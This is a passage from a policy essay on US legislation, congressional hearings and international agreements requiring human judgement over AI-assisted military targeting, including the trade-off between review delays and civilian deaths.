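The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to write such a law in June 2026, as part of the annual defence bill. According to Liang, its draft would put the human-judgement requirement into law and spell out some of what it involves. Systems would have to let people intervene or stop them, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would also set up a central record of failures and near misses.

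The near-miss record may be the most useful part. If an analyst catches a mislabelled school an hour before a strike, the army learns as much about its database as it would from a disaster, and nobody dies. The testing provisions look weaker, since they depend on a Pentagon testing office whose proposed budget has fallen by two-thirds. The House's version left more to the Pentagon, requiring it to update the directive and consider many of the same issues.

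The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December. The June provisions will become law only if that text includes them and Congress passes the bill.

A separate House bill deals more directly with targets that AI proposes. Representatives Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs introduced the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act on 17 July. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that lethal uses of AI-enabled weapons would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop". The word "or" weakens this requirement, because approval alone would be enough and a single click might count as approval. The bill would also write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control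 Over Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

The bill would also require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source that doesn't use AI. This is a good idea with a serious gap, since a commander at Minab could have satisfied the rule by comparing Maven's suggestion with the official record, which was wrong. The rule would be more effective if the second source also had to be recent and separate from the first.

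On 16 September the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body that holds hearings but can't write laws, took up the same problem at its hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The hearing notice named decision-support systems and raised the "erosion of meaningful human control over life-and-death decisions". The five witnesses included Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment and people from Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch. According to Oliverio, witnesses warned that human approval may not ensure control. No witness represented the Pentagon or Palantir, so the hearing was a poor place to learn how reviewers spend their time.

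### The Political Declaration and the UN talks

International texts address automation bias more explicitly than the American proposals. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, had the support of nearly 60 countries by October 2024. Kahn and colleagues quote its provision on training, under which people who use or approve military AI should understand the technology's limits well enough "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". The wording covers military AI generally, so it applies to decision-support systems as well as weapons.

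The declaration isn't legally binding and sets no standard for the training, so a government could report compliance after giving its officers a single afternoon lecture.

Countries are also negotiating over autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty. Under a May 2025 draft, states would "implement measures to detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". Including "detect" improves on the declaration, because a state can't detect bias without measuring it. But the draft concerns autonomous weapons, so it would mostly not cover a system like Maven, where a person approves each strike.

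Negotiators were still working on a draft when they met in September 2026. In a statement to that session, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Bonnie Docherty welcomed the draft's mix of prohibitions and regulations and its emphasis on the human role in using force.

Decision-support systems fit better in a separate set of UN discussions on military AI, held in June 2026. Human Rights Watch said in a briefing for them that AI was already part of decisions about whom to target and how to weigh civilian harm. The discussions were informal exchanges of views, with no treaty text to agree on. They are therefore much further from producing a rule than the forum with a detailed draft, which is mostly about other systems.

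### When delay costs lives

Officers have a serious objection to nearly all these safeguards: people also die while someone is checking. A launcher that escapes during a second review may fire on a city or a base an hour later. Hegseth told senators in spring 2026 that "we absolutely have to stay ahead" on AI and listed targeting cycles among its advantages (Lee, 2026, *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*).

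Sometimes the objection will be right. Suppose software proposes 100 mobile launchers as targets, five of which are really civilian trucks, and a ten-minute check catches four of the five. If each wrong strike would have killed three people, the check saves 12 lives. But ten real launchers drive off during the delay. If each goes on to kill one person, ten people die and the check still saves two lives overall. If each kills two, 20 people die and the check does more harm than good. Armed forces would need their own figures to make this calculation, and they haven't published any.

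The same calculation gives a very different result for buildings, because a school, a factory or a headquarters will still be there in ten minutes, and planners can do most of the checking weeks beforehand. Delay still carries some risk when the target is the people inside, since they may leave. A few minutes of an analyst's time before the war could have saved the Minab school.

Checking also has military value, which the objection leaves out. If a missile hits a drilling rig mistaken for a launcher, the real launcher can still fire, and the record may show that launcher as destroyed. Catching the mistake before the strike protects the troops within the launcher's range as well as the drilling crew.

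Most of the checks also do not cancel out the time the software saves. The Washington Institute notes that Admiral Cooper credits AI with cutting processes from hours or days to seconds. If a five-hour process now takes seconds, adding a ten-minute check still leaves it almost 30 times faster than before. Shabibi found no evidence in the early Somali strikes for the argument that faster targeting protects civilians.

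The objection is hardest to answer when the threat is seconds away, as it seemed to be for the Patriot crew in 2003. A second reviewer or a written reason doesn't help someone with a minute to decide. The Army could only have helped that crew beforehand, with better equipment and training on false alarms.
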